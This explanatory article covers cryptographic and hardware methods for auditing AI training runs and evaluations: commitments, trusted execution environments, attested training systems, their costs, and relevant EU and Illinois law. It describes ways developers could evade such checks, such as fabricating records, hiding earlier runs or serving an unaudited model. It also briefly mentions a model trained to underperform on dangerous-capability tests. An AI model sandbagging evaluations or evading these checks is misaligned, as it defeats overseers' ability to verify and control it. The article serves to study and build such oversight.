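# Privacy-preserving audits of AI training runs: verifying the data used and the compute consumed

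## What an audit of a training run has to establish

A privacy-preserving audit of an AI training run lets an outsider check a developer's claims about how it trained a model, such as which data it used or how much computation it spent, while the developer keeps the data, model and method secret. Work on these audits spans cryptography, chip security and regulation. Lawmakers have begun to impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and copyright holders want to know whether their work was used. Governments would also need a way to check on one another if they ever agreed to limit AI development.

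Suppose a company releases a language model and declares that it trained the model on a particular dataset, D, using fewer than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and European law places extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For scale, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) cites about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider has to check the company's declaration without seeing D, because it contains licensed books and customers' messages. The outsider also can't see the training code or the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), which competitors would like to have.

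The company may have reasons to misreport a training run even if it means no harm. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security startup Mithril Security, Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out that competition and the experimental nature of the work push developers to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made to get it working.

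### Five claims in one declaration

The declaration can contain several claims, and they call for different evidence:

- The trainer used this data. A customer might want to know, for instance, that the model really saw the safety examples the company advertises.
- The trainer did not use that data: pirated books, say, or texts on writing software exploits, or the questions of the exam on which the model later scored so well.
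- The computation stayed below a bound, here 10^25 FLOP.
- The trainer followed the procedure it described, with the stated code, settings and filters.
- No other run took place. The declared model is all that the company trained, or at least all that it trained above some size.

A trainer can support a claim that it used certain data with comparative ease, because it has the evidence and can show it. It points to the documents in its records and demonstrates that the recorded training on them produces the recorded weights. The procedure is similar, though the trainer would rather not show the code.

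Claims about what did not happen are harder to verify because they depend on the record being complete, and nothing inside a record can prove that. An auditor can check every document in D, find no pirated books, and still not know whether the company also trained on documents it never listed.

A compute bound includes a negative claim, that the company used no more computation than it reported. Suppose its records show 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the auditor confirms every step. The true total is still over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the "random" weights at the start of the record came from an earlier, unlisted run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, mention the extreme version of this trick, in which the trainer declares the finished weights to be the starting point. Creating the dataset can also take computation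 that the training record leaves out. Under *Recital 111* of the Act, the count includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main run, so the auditor of a compute claim may also have to ask where the data came from.

The claim that no other run took place is about every chip the company owns or rents, not about the model, so even a perfect record of one run is no evidence for it.

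The audit also needs to tie all of these claims to one identifiable set of weights. Otherwise, as Aguirre and Millet note, an auditor can correctly certify one model while the company serves a different one to its users.

### Who wants to hide what, and from whom

The trainer trains the model and makes claims about the run, and the auditor checks those claims. Papers in the field usually call the trainer the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier". The machine operator runs the computers, and may be a cloud company or the trainer itself.

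The trainer wants to convince the auditor while revealing as little as possible. Its weights are valuable to thieves, its data may be subject to licences or privacy law, and its method sets it apart from its rivals. A dishonest trainer also wants to hide whatever makes its claim false, so an outsider may be unable to tell legitimate secrecy from fraud.

The auditor wants to learn whether the trainer's claims are true, but it also has information to keep from the trainer. A trainer that knows in advance which parts of the record the auditor will inspect can keep only those parts accurate. European law addresses a similar problem for tests on finished models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access to the model.

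A separate machine operator has little stake in the claims, but it physically controls the hardware and, on an ordinary computer, can read what runs there, so the trainer wants protection from it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the same arrangement for everyday cloud software, where developer, hardware operator and user may be three parties with no reason to trust one another. But when a trainer owns its data centre, the party that controls the hardware also has the motive to cheat.

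### What happens during a run

Training repeats one short procedure, called a step, many times. In each step, the computers run the model on a batch of examples from the dataset and measure how wrong its predictions are. They also calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. Software called the optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly, usually drawing on a running record of earlier gradients.

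The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's memory, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Checkpoints are large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. Checkpoints are the natural evidence for an audit because trainers make them anyway and each one should follow from the one before. Together with the code, the settings, the order of the data and the random seeds (the numbers that fix every "random" choice), they form the training transcript, the trainer's full record of the run.

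### The tools

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or the whole of D. Changing one comma in a file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string.

A hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The company can post the hash of the training dataset D on the day training starts. If it later gives an auditor an altered dataset, that dataset's hash won't match the posted one.

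With a bare hash, though, anyone who can guess the data can confirm the guess. If the company hashes each document separately and publishes the list, a newspaper can hash one of its own articles and look for the result in the list. If the company hashes its FLOP count rounded to two significant digits, there are only 90 candidates for each power of ten, and anyone can try them all instantly. To prevent this, the company can hash the data together with a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret until it wants to open the commitment. Nobody can check a guess against the hash without knowing the salt.

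A Merkle tree does the same job for many items at once. The trainer hashes each document with its own salt, then hashes those results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and carries on until one value remains, the root. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every document. To show later that one document belongs to the set, it reveals that document, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level: for a billion documents, about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes a single value before the run,

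H( H(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights) ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. From then on it can't quietly swap the dataset or the starting weights for others.

Commitments stop a trainer from later changing its account of a run, but that account may have been false from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that a trainer producing all the commitments itself can fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place. An audit therefore needs evidence that ties the commitments to what the chips actually did.

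One candidate is the trusted execution environment, or TEE, an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its data before writing them to memory. Running code there, so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter it, is called confidential computing. For example, a company could train on patient records in a rented data centre without the centre's staff being able to read them. The hardware hashes the code as it loads, which is called measurement. In remote attestation, the chip then signs a report of those measurements with a key that traces back to a secret built into it at the factory. A distant auditor could thus receive a signed statement that a particular chip loaded a training program with a particular hash. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. The second assumption is bigger when the trainer owns the machine.

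RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short entry in a security guide, also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance. Remote attestation is much narrower. It identifies the software, but someone still has to read that software to find out what it does. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who gets a valid attestation for a program written by someone else. Running that program unaltered could guarantee either the user's privacy or the retention of all their data.

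The other main candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else. A company that has committed to its FLOP count could prove that the hidden number is below 10^25 without disclosing it. This proof is easy for cryptographers, but it doesn't establish that the hidden number is the true count. For that, the company would have to prove things about the training itself, which is far more work. Repeated proofs can also leak information about the dataset. Each proof reveals only its answer, but an auditor who may ask about one article after another can eventually learn a good part of what the dataset contains.

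### What would count as a proof

Choi and colleagues turned the problem into a definition, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer really used an ordered dataset D\*, with settings M\*, and ended with weights W\*. It gives the auditor a dataset, the settings and a witness J, meaning supporting evidence from the run; in their scheme this is the series of checkpoints. The auditor runs a test that ends in acceptance or rejection. The test is valid if it meets two conditions:

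- When the trainer reports D\* truthfully, the auditor accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- When the trainer reports any other dataset D, with whatever false settings and checkpoints it can feasibly compute, the auditor rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be much smaller than one half. They allow for the auditor's random choice of samples and for small variations introduced by the hardware. Because of these variations, an honest rerun of the same training doesn't give exactly the same weights. The second condition, which cryptographers call soundness, is that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability.

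How small the chance of an undetected lie has to be depends on the trainer. Choi and colleagues assume a trainer that will lie only if it expects not to be caught. A one-in-three chance of exposure may deter a large company that has a reputation to protect and faces a heavy fine, but it may not deter a government hiding a military project.

The second condition depends on two properties. The first, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness, is that the auditor must be able to notice if the trainer invents a sequence of checkpoints that real training on D could not have produced. The other, uniqueness, is that the trainer must not be able to find a different dataset and settings that would lead to the same final weights through genuine training. Otherwise it could train on pirated books and afterwards construct a run without them that ends with the same weights. This is why rules about the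 starting weights and the order of the data are important.

The definition covers data, and an auditor who has the data and the settings can also work out how much computation the declared run needed. Shavit had earlier set out a more demanding problem, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", in which the trainer must also prove its settings. Neither covers runs that the trainer does not declare.

An auditor could nearly satisfy the definition by repeating the whole run, leaving aside small hardware variations. Choi and colleagues reject this because a government that did it routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. An audit therefore has to use far less compute than training, which limits what it can detect. Suppose a trainer swaps ten documents in a dataset of a billion and the auditor examines a million at random. The chance of finding at least one of the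 ten is about 1%. Choi and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect lies about a substantial fraction of the data. That may be enough for a regulator worried about bulk copying, but the audit would probably miss a handful of documents that plant a hidden backdoor.

Auditing also costs the trainer money. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a method that slows the run by a few per cent could be economically rational for frontier models, but one that doubles the cost could not.

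The last requirement is confidentiality, which the definition does not cover. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives the data and the weights and that everyone trusts it to protect them, and they leave confidentiality to future work. They also describe their own tests as heuristics without a proof of robustness. A full solution must let honest trainers pass, reject false claims with high probability, use much less compute than training, and reveal nothing to the auditor beyond the result. Most of the difficulty comes from meeting all four requirements at once. The auditor could inspect the record directly if secrecy were not required, or more or less repeat the run if compute were not limited.

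### Rules that already depend on such claims

The company's FLOP count affects its legal duties in the EU. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and a model with those capabilities is classed as having systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

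Developers estimate their own training compute. Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and supply information that demonstrates this. *Recital 112* justifies such early notice on the ground that developers allocate their computing well in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the use of training compute partly because it is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". They also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Developers may estimate compute from chip usage or from the model's design, within an error margin of 30% according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and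 Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that was not notified, it can designate it as one, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Claims about data get an even lighter check. Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to identify the main datasets, describe what they scraped from the web, and give the size of the data for each type of content in one of three very broad ranges. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they have to name a private third-party dataset only if it is already publicly known, unless they licensed it commercially from rightsholders. Large developers must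 list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by volume, so a site's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it wasn't scraped.

Under the notice, developers should fill in the form "in good faith". The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, may verify that they have filled it in correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice expressly rules out checks on whether a developer used specific content. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

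The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office nonetheless calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" in the Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

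The Commission has broad legal powers. *Article 91* in the Commission's edition lets it ask for any information it needs to assess compliance, which could well include training records, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model, using independent experts if it wishes. The implementing regulation of July 2026 lists the access that such an evaluation may involve: programming interfaces, source code, weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Training data and training logs are not on the list, but the Commission could still ask for them, because the list is open-ended and extends to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Even so, the Commission would be examining records that the developer made and kept, and fines deter false records only to the extent that somebody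 can detect them.

The nearest thing to an outside check in the United States is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and goes further than the earlier California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that under the other frameworks, developers mostly write their own documentation. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

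The auditors will examine compliance with the Act. LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) describes duties to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports before deploying new models and report critical safety incidents. The summary includes no requirement to prove what was in a training set or how many operations a run took. The auditor may well ask for such records, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a right of access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, with protection for trade secrets. But the Act's coverage depends on the operation count, so a developer that wrongly puts its count below 10^26 never hires an auditor.

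An agreement between states would have no regulator above the parties to fine them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this situation with earlier treaties. Nuclear safeguards rely on material accounting and site inspections, and the chemical weapons regime also includes routine inspections of declared facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime.

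## Why model evaluations came first

Researchers have already built working private audits for a different kind of claim, about how a finished model scores on a test. The two sides distrust each other here too. The company won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't hand over its questions because the company could train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting the model and the test together inside a TEE.

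### A test inside a sealed machine

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the test set. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret. The secret key stays inside.
2. The chip signs an attestation covering the software image and the public key, which the trainer and the auditor each check.
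3. The trainer encrypts its model so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the audit code and the questions.
4. The TEE decrypts both uploads and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code in either upload from tampering with the rest of the system.
5. The TEE releases a single aggregate score. It also signs an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test set, and posts this to a public log. Then it shuts down.

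Schnabl and colleagues also run the public service in a TEE, to stop a company from serving a model other than the one that passed the audit. That TEE fetches the audit record from the log, hashes the model the company loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. Each reply to a user comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score.

If a model is too big for the TEE, a preparatory step quantises it, storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement that the small model came from the big one. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small model as a valid approximation for the full one. This seems like the weakest part of the design, since the signature proves where the small model came from but not that the two behave alike. The TEE will also produce a valid attestation of a misleading score if a company has trained its model to underperform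 on dangerous tasks.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE (also called an enclave). The prototype could use only ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so the team chose a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters quantised to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summarisation and toxic output. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on CPUs without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

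| | Enclave | CPU, same number of cores | CPU, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a piece of text about four characters long. Per token, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as a plain CPU with the same number of cores, and the plain CPU cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's conclusion gives 21.7 for the enclave, but in its own table that is the ratio for the plain CPU.)

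Most of that factor of 48 comes from running without a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine.

The enclave did not cause the drop in accuracy from 58.9% to 51.4%, since the 4-bit model did about as badly outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop to quantisation and a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). They attribute the small differences among the three CPU runs to random sampling, which is plausible because a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

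Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with its confidential mode on and off, and found that running a model confidentially reduced throughput by about 1–3%, or by 30–40% when the software was badly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they measured only how much the protection slows the machine, not whether it works.

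*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live deployment of a similar method on a company's proprietary model. The benchmark consortium MLCommons and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions, inside an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, so Google owned both the model and the machine, and the secrecy of the questions depended on the enclave. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

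To avoid relying on a single chip maker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But one broken TEE would then be enough to leak the model and the questions.

### From a test to a training run

Training a model takes far more compute than testing it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so testing the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a million tokens takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a test of a billion tokens would use less than 1/40,000 of the training compute. A million-token test of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and the Llama 3.1 405B training run used 2.4 billion times as much.

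Overhead is easier to accept in a model evaluation than in a training run. At the prototype's prices, a million tokens cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU, and few auditors would abandon an audit over a difference of about $57. If each of the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour (round numbers assumed for illustration), the run would take about 67 days and cost about $53 million. A 10% slowdown would add more than $5 million.

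Confidential computing also slows training more than testing, because the chips in a training run have to communicate constantly. Test questions are independent, so an auditor can spread them over many enclaves that never exchange anything. In training, each chip computes a gradient from its own share of the data, and the chips must exchange messages to combine their gradients before the next step. Confidential hardware encrypts and authenticates each message, which takes time.

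*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the usual method of combining gradients, each of n chips performs 4(n − 1) encryptions or decryptions per exchange. The largest model tested, GPT-2-XL, needed 142 exchanges per training step, which comes to 1,704 operations per chip when training on four chips. Training ran about 42 times slower than without protection, but bundling the messages into larger packets reduced the slowdown to about 3 times. Lee, Wang and colleagues had to emulate the encryption in software because NVIDIA hadn't released the driver for it.

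Asad and Grunseid used real, newer hardware and measured a much smaller loss of 10–13% for training on eight linked GPUs, but these were all in one machine. Neither study measured the encrypted traffic between machines that a run on 16,384 chips would depend on.

The training data are also harder to check. A test set is small enough to load into protected memory and hash once. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used a protected virtual machine with 128 gigabytes of memory for its work on attested training, several hundred times less than that text would need. So the data have to stay on ordinary disks, where the machine's operator can alter them. The training software also reads the records in random order. A hash taken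 at the start doesn't show that the software later read the same records.

One hash can identify a model throughout an evaluation because its weights stay fixed, but training changes the weights at every step, or about a million times if we also assume 16 million tokens per batch. Hashing 810 gigabytes of weights after each step would be impractical, so the auditor has to rely on evidence that the right software kept running for two months, while machines failed and engineers changed the settings. By contrast, each session in Schnabl and colleagues' design starts with blank memory and nothing carries over.

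Small rounding differences also matter more in training audits than in model evaluations. They can change a few answers in a test without much effect on the score, but an auditor who replays part of a training run has to tell them apart from cheating.

An evaluation auditor also has more control, because it brings its own questions and code and the trainer supplies only the model. In an audit of a training run, the trainer supplies almost everything. A test score describes something that happened inside the enclave, while a trainer's claim that it did not use certain data also concerns what happened outside it.

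Finally, an evaluation is easy to repeat. If researchers later find a flaw in the chip, the auditor can rerun the test on a patched machine for a few dollars, but nobody will repeat a $50 million training run for that reason. An evaluation also works on models that companies have already trained, which an attestation of training can't cover because it has to start before the first training step.

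### Who pays for confidential computing

Customers already pay for the technology that private evaluations need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the typical case, in which neither the customer who supplies the data nor the owner of the model wants to rely on trust in the company that runs the machines. A cloud company can therefore sell a service in which it proves that it has no access to the data or the weights.

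Several companies offer services of this kind. Gloria Z lists private AI systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as already in production, and takes them as a sign of market demand. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes its approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

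In such services, the user's app checks the TEE's attestation before sending any data. Gloria Z points out that an auditor would do nearly the same. Much of the technology for private evaluations therefore exists because companies wanted to sell privacy. They have less reason to make it withstand a hostile government because, as Gloria Z argues, the extra protection would bring them little benefit.

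When a developer trains on its own data and its own machines, it fills all three roles. No customer needs to be convinced that the operator can't read the data, so a 10% slowdown seems to bring no benefit. There is still some commercial demand, because some developers rent their computers. Lee and colleagues motivate their study with the risk that a cloud provider could steal training data or weights.

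Fear of theft could also persuade a developer to use confidential computing on its own machines. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't access them directly. A developer that did this for security would already have much of the equipment for an outside audit. But their paper doesn't cover training, or the security of the links between accelerators that a large training run needs.

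Regulation could create the missing demand, but it hasn't so far, because developers are allowed to estimate their own training compute. The law mostly concerns training, although most of the existing tools are for inference, the running of a finished model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds such as the EU's don't cover inference. Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially.

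Those ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and was slightly more cautious on the other two. The ratings measure only whether the underlying technology is available. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

It's hard to say how much of the lag is due to a lack of customers and how much to technical problems, because vendors tend to solve the problems customers pay them to solve. But demand alone wouldn't be enough. A paying customer might get NVIDIA and the cloud companies to speed up encrypted traffic between machines, but would still have no evidence about a run that the trainer never declared.

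### What exactly lags behind

The theory of training audits is, if anything, older than that of evaluation audits. Proof-of-learning schemes, in which an auditor replays parts of a recorded run, date from 2021. Schnabl and colleagues cite work from the same year that used TEEs to protect gradients in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Choi and colleagues defined what would count as a proof of training data two years before *Attestable Audits* appeared.

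No audit of training has been attested, large and in real use all at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues produced attestations of training, but for a model with 124 million parameters on a single GPU, about 3,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Asad and Grunseid trained models with more than 40 billion parameters in confidential mode, but they were timing the hardware and left attestation out of their measurements. Neither study audited a company's actual training run.

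Evaluations are ahead mainly because outside organisations have now used the method on a company's own model. The lead isn't enormous, because that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a lightweight one from 2025 and the tests consisted of prompts and answers. Many current evaluations have the model use tools and work on a task for hours, often with internet access, and an enclave would have to control those connections without spoiling the test.

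## Training inside attested hardware

A TEE that can run a private test can also, in principle, run the training. It then signs a statement linking the input data and settings to the resulting weights, so the auditor has evidence about the computation beyond the trainer's account of it. Several research groups have built such systems, mostly for small models.

### A whole run in one enclave

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes what it calls the first software framework for hardware-backed attestations about machine learning. It uses Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE that protects a single program rather than a whole machine. The Gramine compatibility layer lets ordinary Python code run inside the enclave, including PyTorch, a standard library for training models. Gramine hashes the program files in advance, and these hashes feed into SGX's measurement of the enclave,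 so the measurement changes if the operator swaps in a different training script.

A short script called the measurer hashes each data file while reading it into the enclave's memory. PyTorch then trains the model on that copy, which the operator can't access. When training ends, the script hashes the finished model, and the hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the weights.

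Signing and hashing add almost nothing to the running time. Signing took at most about 30 milliseconds, and hashing at most a second or two. The largest relative overhead was 0.32%, for a network of 12,290 parameters that trained in 11 seconds.

The training itself was slow, though, because SGX runs on the CPU. A text classifier with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to go through 37,500 film reviews five times. Llama 3.1 405B has about 200,000 times as many parameters, and its training text is far too big to load into an enclave. A version for language models therefore needs a GPU inside the protected area and a way to check data that stay outside it.

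### How PAL\*M attests a training run

Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose team includes several of Laminator's designers, built PAL\*M to do both. It relies on Intel TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine, meaning a simulated computer with its own operating system. An attested training run works like this:

1. The trainer's server starts a virtual machine from a software image that contains the operating system, the training software and PAL\*M's measuring scripts. Intel's TDX module, a trusted piece of software on the processor, hashes the image as it loads.
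2. An NVIDIA H100 GPU produces its own attestation, which covers its firmware, driver and security settings. The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on encryption keys, so the server's operator can't read or alter what passes between them.
3. Somebody sends a request that names the operation (here, training), the inputs and a "challenge", a value that shows later that the evidence is fresh. The auditor doesn't have to be online, so for training the challenge can come from a timestamp.
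4. The virtual machine hashes the architecture, the settings, the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). It trains the model on the GPU and hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor puts all these hashes into a report, together with the measurement of the software image, and seals the report with a secret key. A separate Intel enclave checks the seal and signs the report. The signed version is called a quote.
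6. The auditor checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hashes with reference values, which are lists of known good hashes. Intel and NVIDIA supply these for their own components. For a dataset, they have to come from an authority that the auditor trusts.

If the trainer starts the virtual machine from an image with a backdoor, the quote contains the wrong image hash. If the trainer connects an ordinary GPU, the GPU's attestation is missing. Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker get a false quote accepted. Tamarin found none. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not model physical attacks.

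The auditor sees only hashes, which keep the data, settings and weights secret unless someone can guess their contents. PAL\*M's definitions use unsalted hashes, so the trainer would have to add a salt to anything guessable, such as a settings file.

PAL\*M can attest to other operations, including preprocessing a dataset, fine-tuning a model and quantising it. The auditor can chain these attestations together, because the output hash of one operation should reappear as an input hash of the next. Even a simple training run needs such a chain, because the software trains on tokenised text, and the auditor can't link the hash of that text to the hash of the original documents without an attestation of the preprocessing.

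Auditors need to be similarly careful about the starting weights. The attestation for fine-tuning includes a hash of the starting model, but the definition lists no starting weights for training from scratch, presumably because the software creates them. An auditor worried about a hidden earlier run would therefore have to check that the code draws these weights at random.

### Hashing data that arrive in random order

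PAL\*M stores a large dataset on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it after it is first hashed. It therefore hashes each record (a document or a fixed-length piece of text) when the training software reads it.

It then has to combine millions of record hashes into one value that doesn't depend on the order of the records. Chaining the hashes, where each record is hashed together with the previous result, would give a different value for every random order, so the auditor would have no fixed reference value to compare it with.

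PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the record hashes together:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^M_b

M is the collection of records the software read, h(b) is the hash of record b as a number, and M_b is the number of times the software read that record. The multiplication is modulo a large prime, which means the result is the remainder after dividing the product by that prime.

If a dataset has three records whose hashes are 7, 12 and 5, their product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by a tiny prime, 101. Reading the records in another order gives the same result, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. If the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash is 6, the product is 504 and the remainder is 100, so the auditor notices the change.

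With such a small prime, cheating would be easy. For example, two records with hashes 2 and 8 also give 16. PAL\*M uses a prime 2,048 bits long, and Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that an operator could get the right result from wrong records only by breaking the multiset hash, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

Before hashing a record, PAL\*M joins it to its index, the number that marks its place in the dataset. Otherwise, the operator could swap records 3 and 8 when the software requests them, and the product would still be correct. This would let the operator choose the order of the training data, which can affect the resulting model. With the index included, record 8 delivered in place of record 3 has a different hash, so the product is wrong.

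The multiset hash doesn't record the order the software chose, so an auditor who wants to repeat part of the run would also need the random seed.

Repeated reading is a bigger complication. If the software reads the three records twice, the result is 16² = 256, which leaves a remainder of 54. An auditor who knows there were two passes can square the reference value and also get 54. But a trainer may show the model its best sources several times and other sources only in part. A run that crashes and returns to an earlier checkpoint may also read some records again. Chantasantitam and colleagues limit the method to operations that read every record exactly once. For anything else they suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more hashing for each record.

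The reference value can also be in the wrong form, since the publisher of a dataset is more likely to post an ordinary hash than a multiset hash. PAL\*M can read the dataset once, compute both hashes and attest that they were computed from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. At that rate the whole collection would take over nine hours, but the trainer would have to do it only once.

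### What the measuring cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M on one server with a single H100. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch. They also fine-tuned three newer models, with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows results with the data left on disk.

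| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics, all of BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Preprocessing, 1/100 of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because they give the extra time as a share of the new total. For the dataset statistics, for instance, the paper reports 42.5%, while the added time is 74% of the original time. The abstract's figure of less than 11% for common operations uses the same measure. It holds for training and fine-tuning, but the MMLU test and a chat session with the Llama model were slightly higher, at 11.2% and 11.4%.

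The results in the table differ because hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the software does with it next. Hashing therefore adds proportionally more time to counting the words in a record, which takes only about 4 milliseconds, than to training GPT-2 on it, which takes 43 milliseconds. When the team loaded all of BookCorpus into protected memory and hashed it once, the overhead on training fell to about 0.01%.

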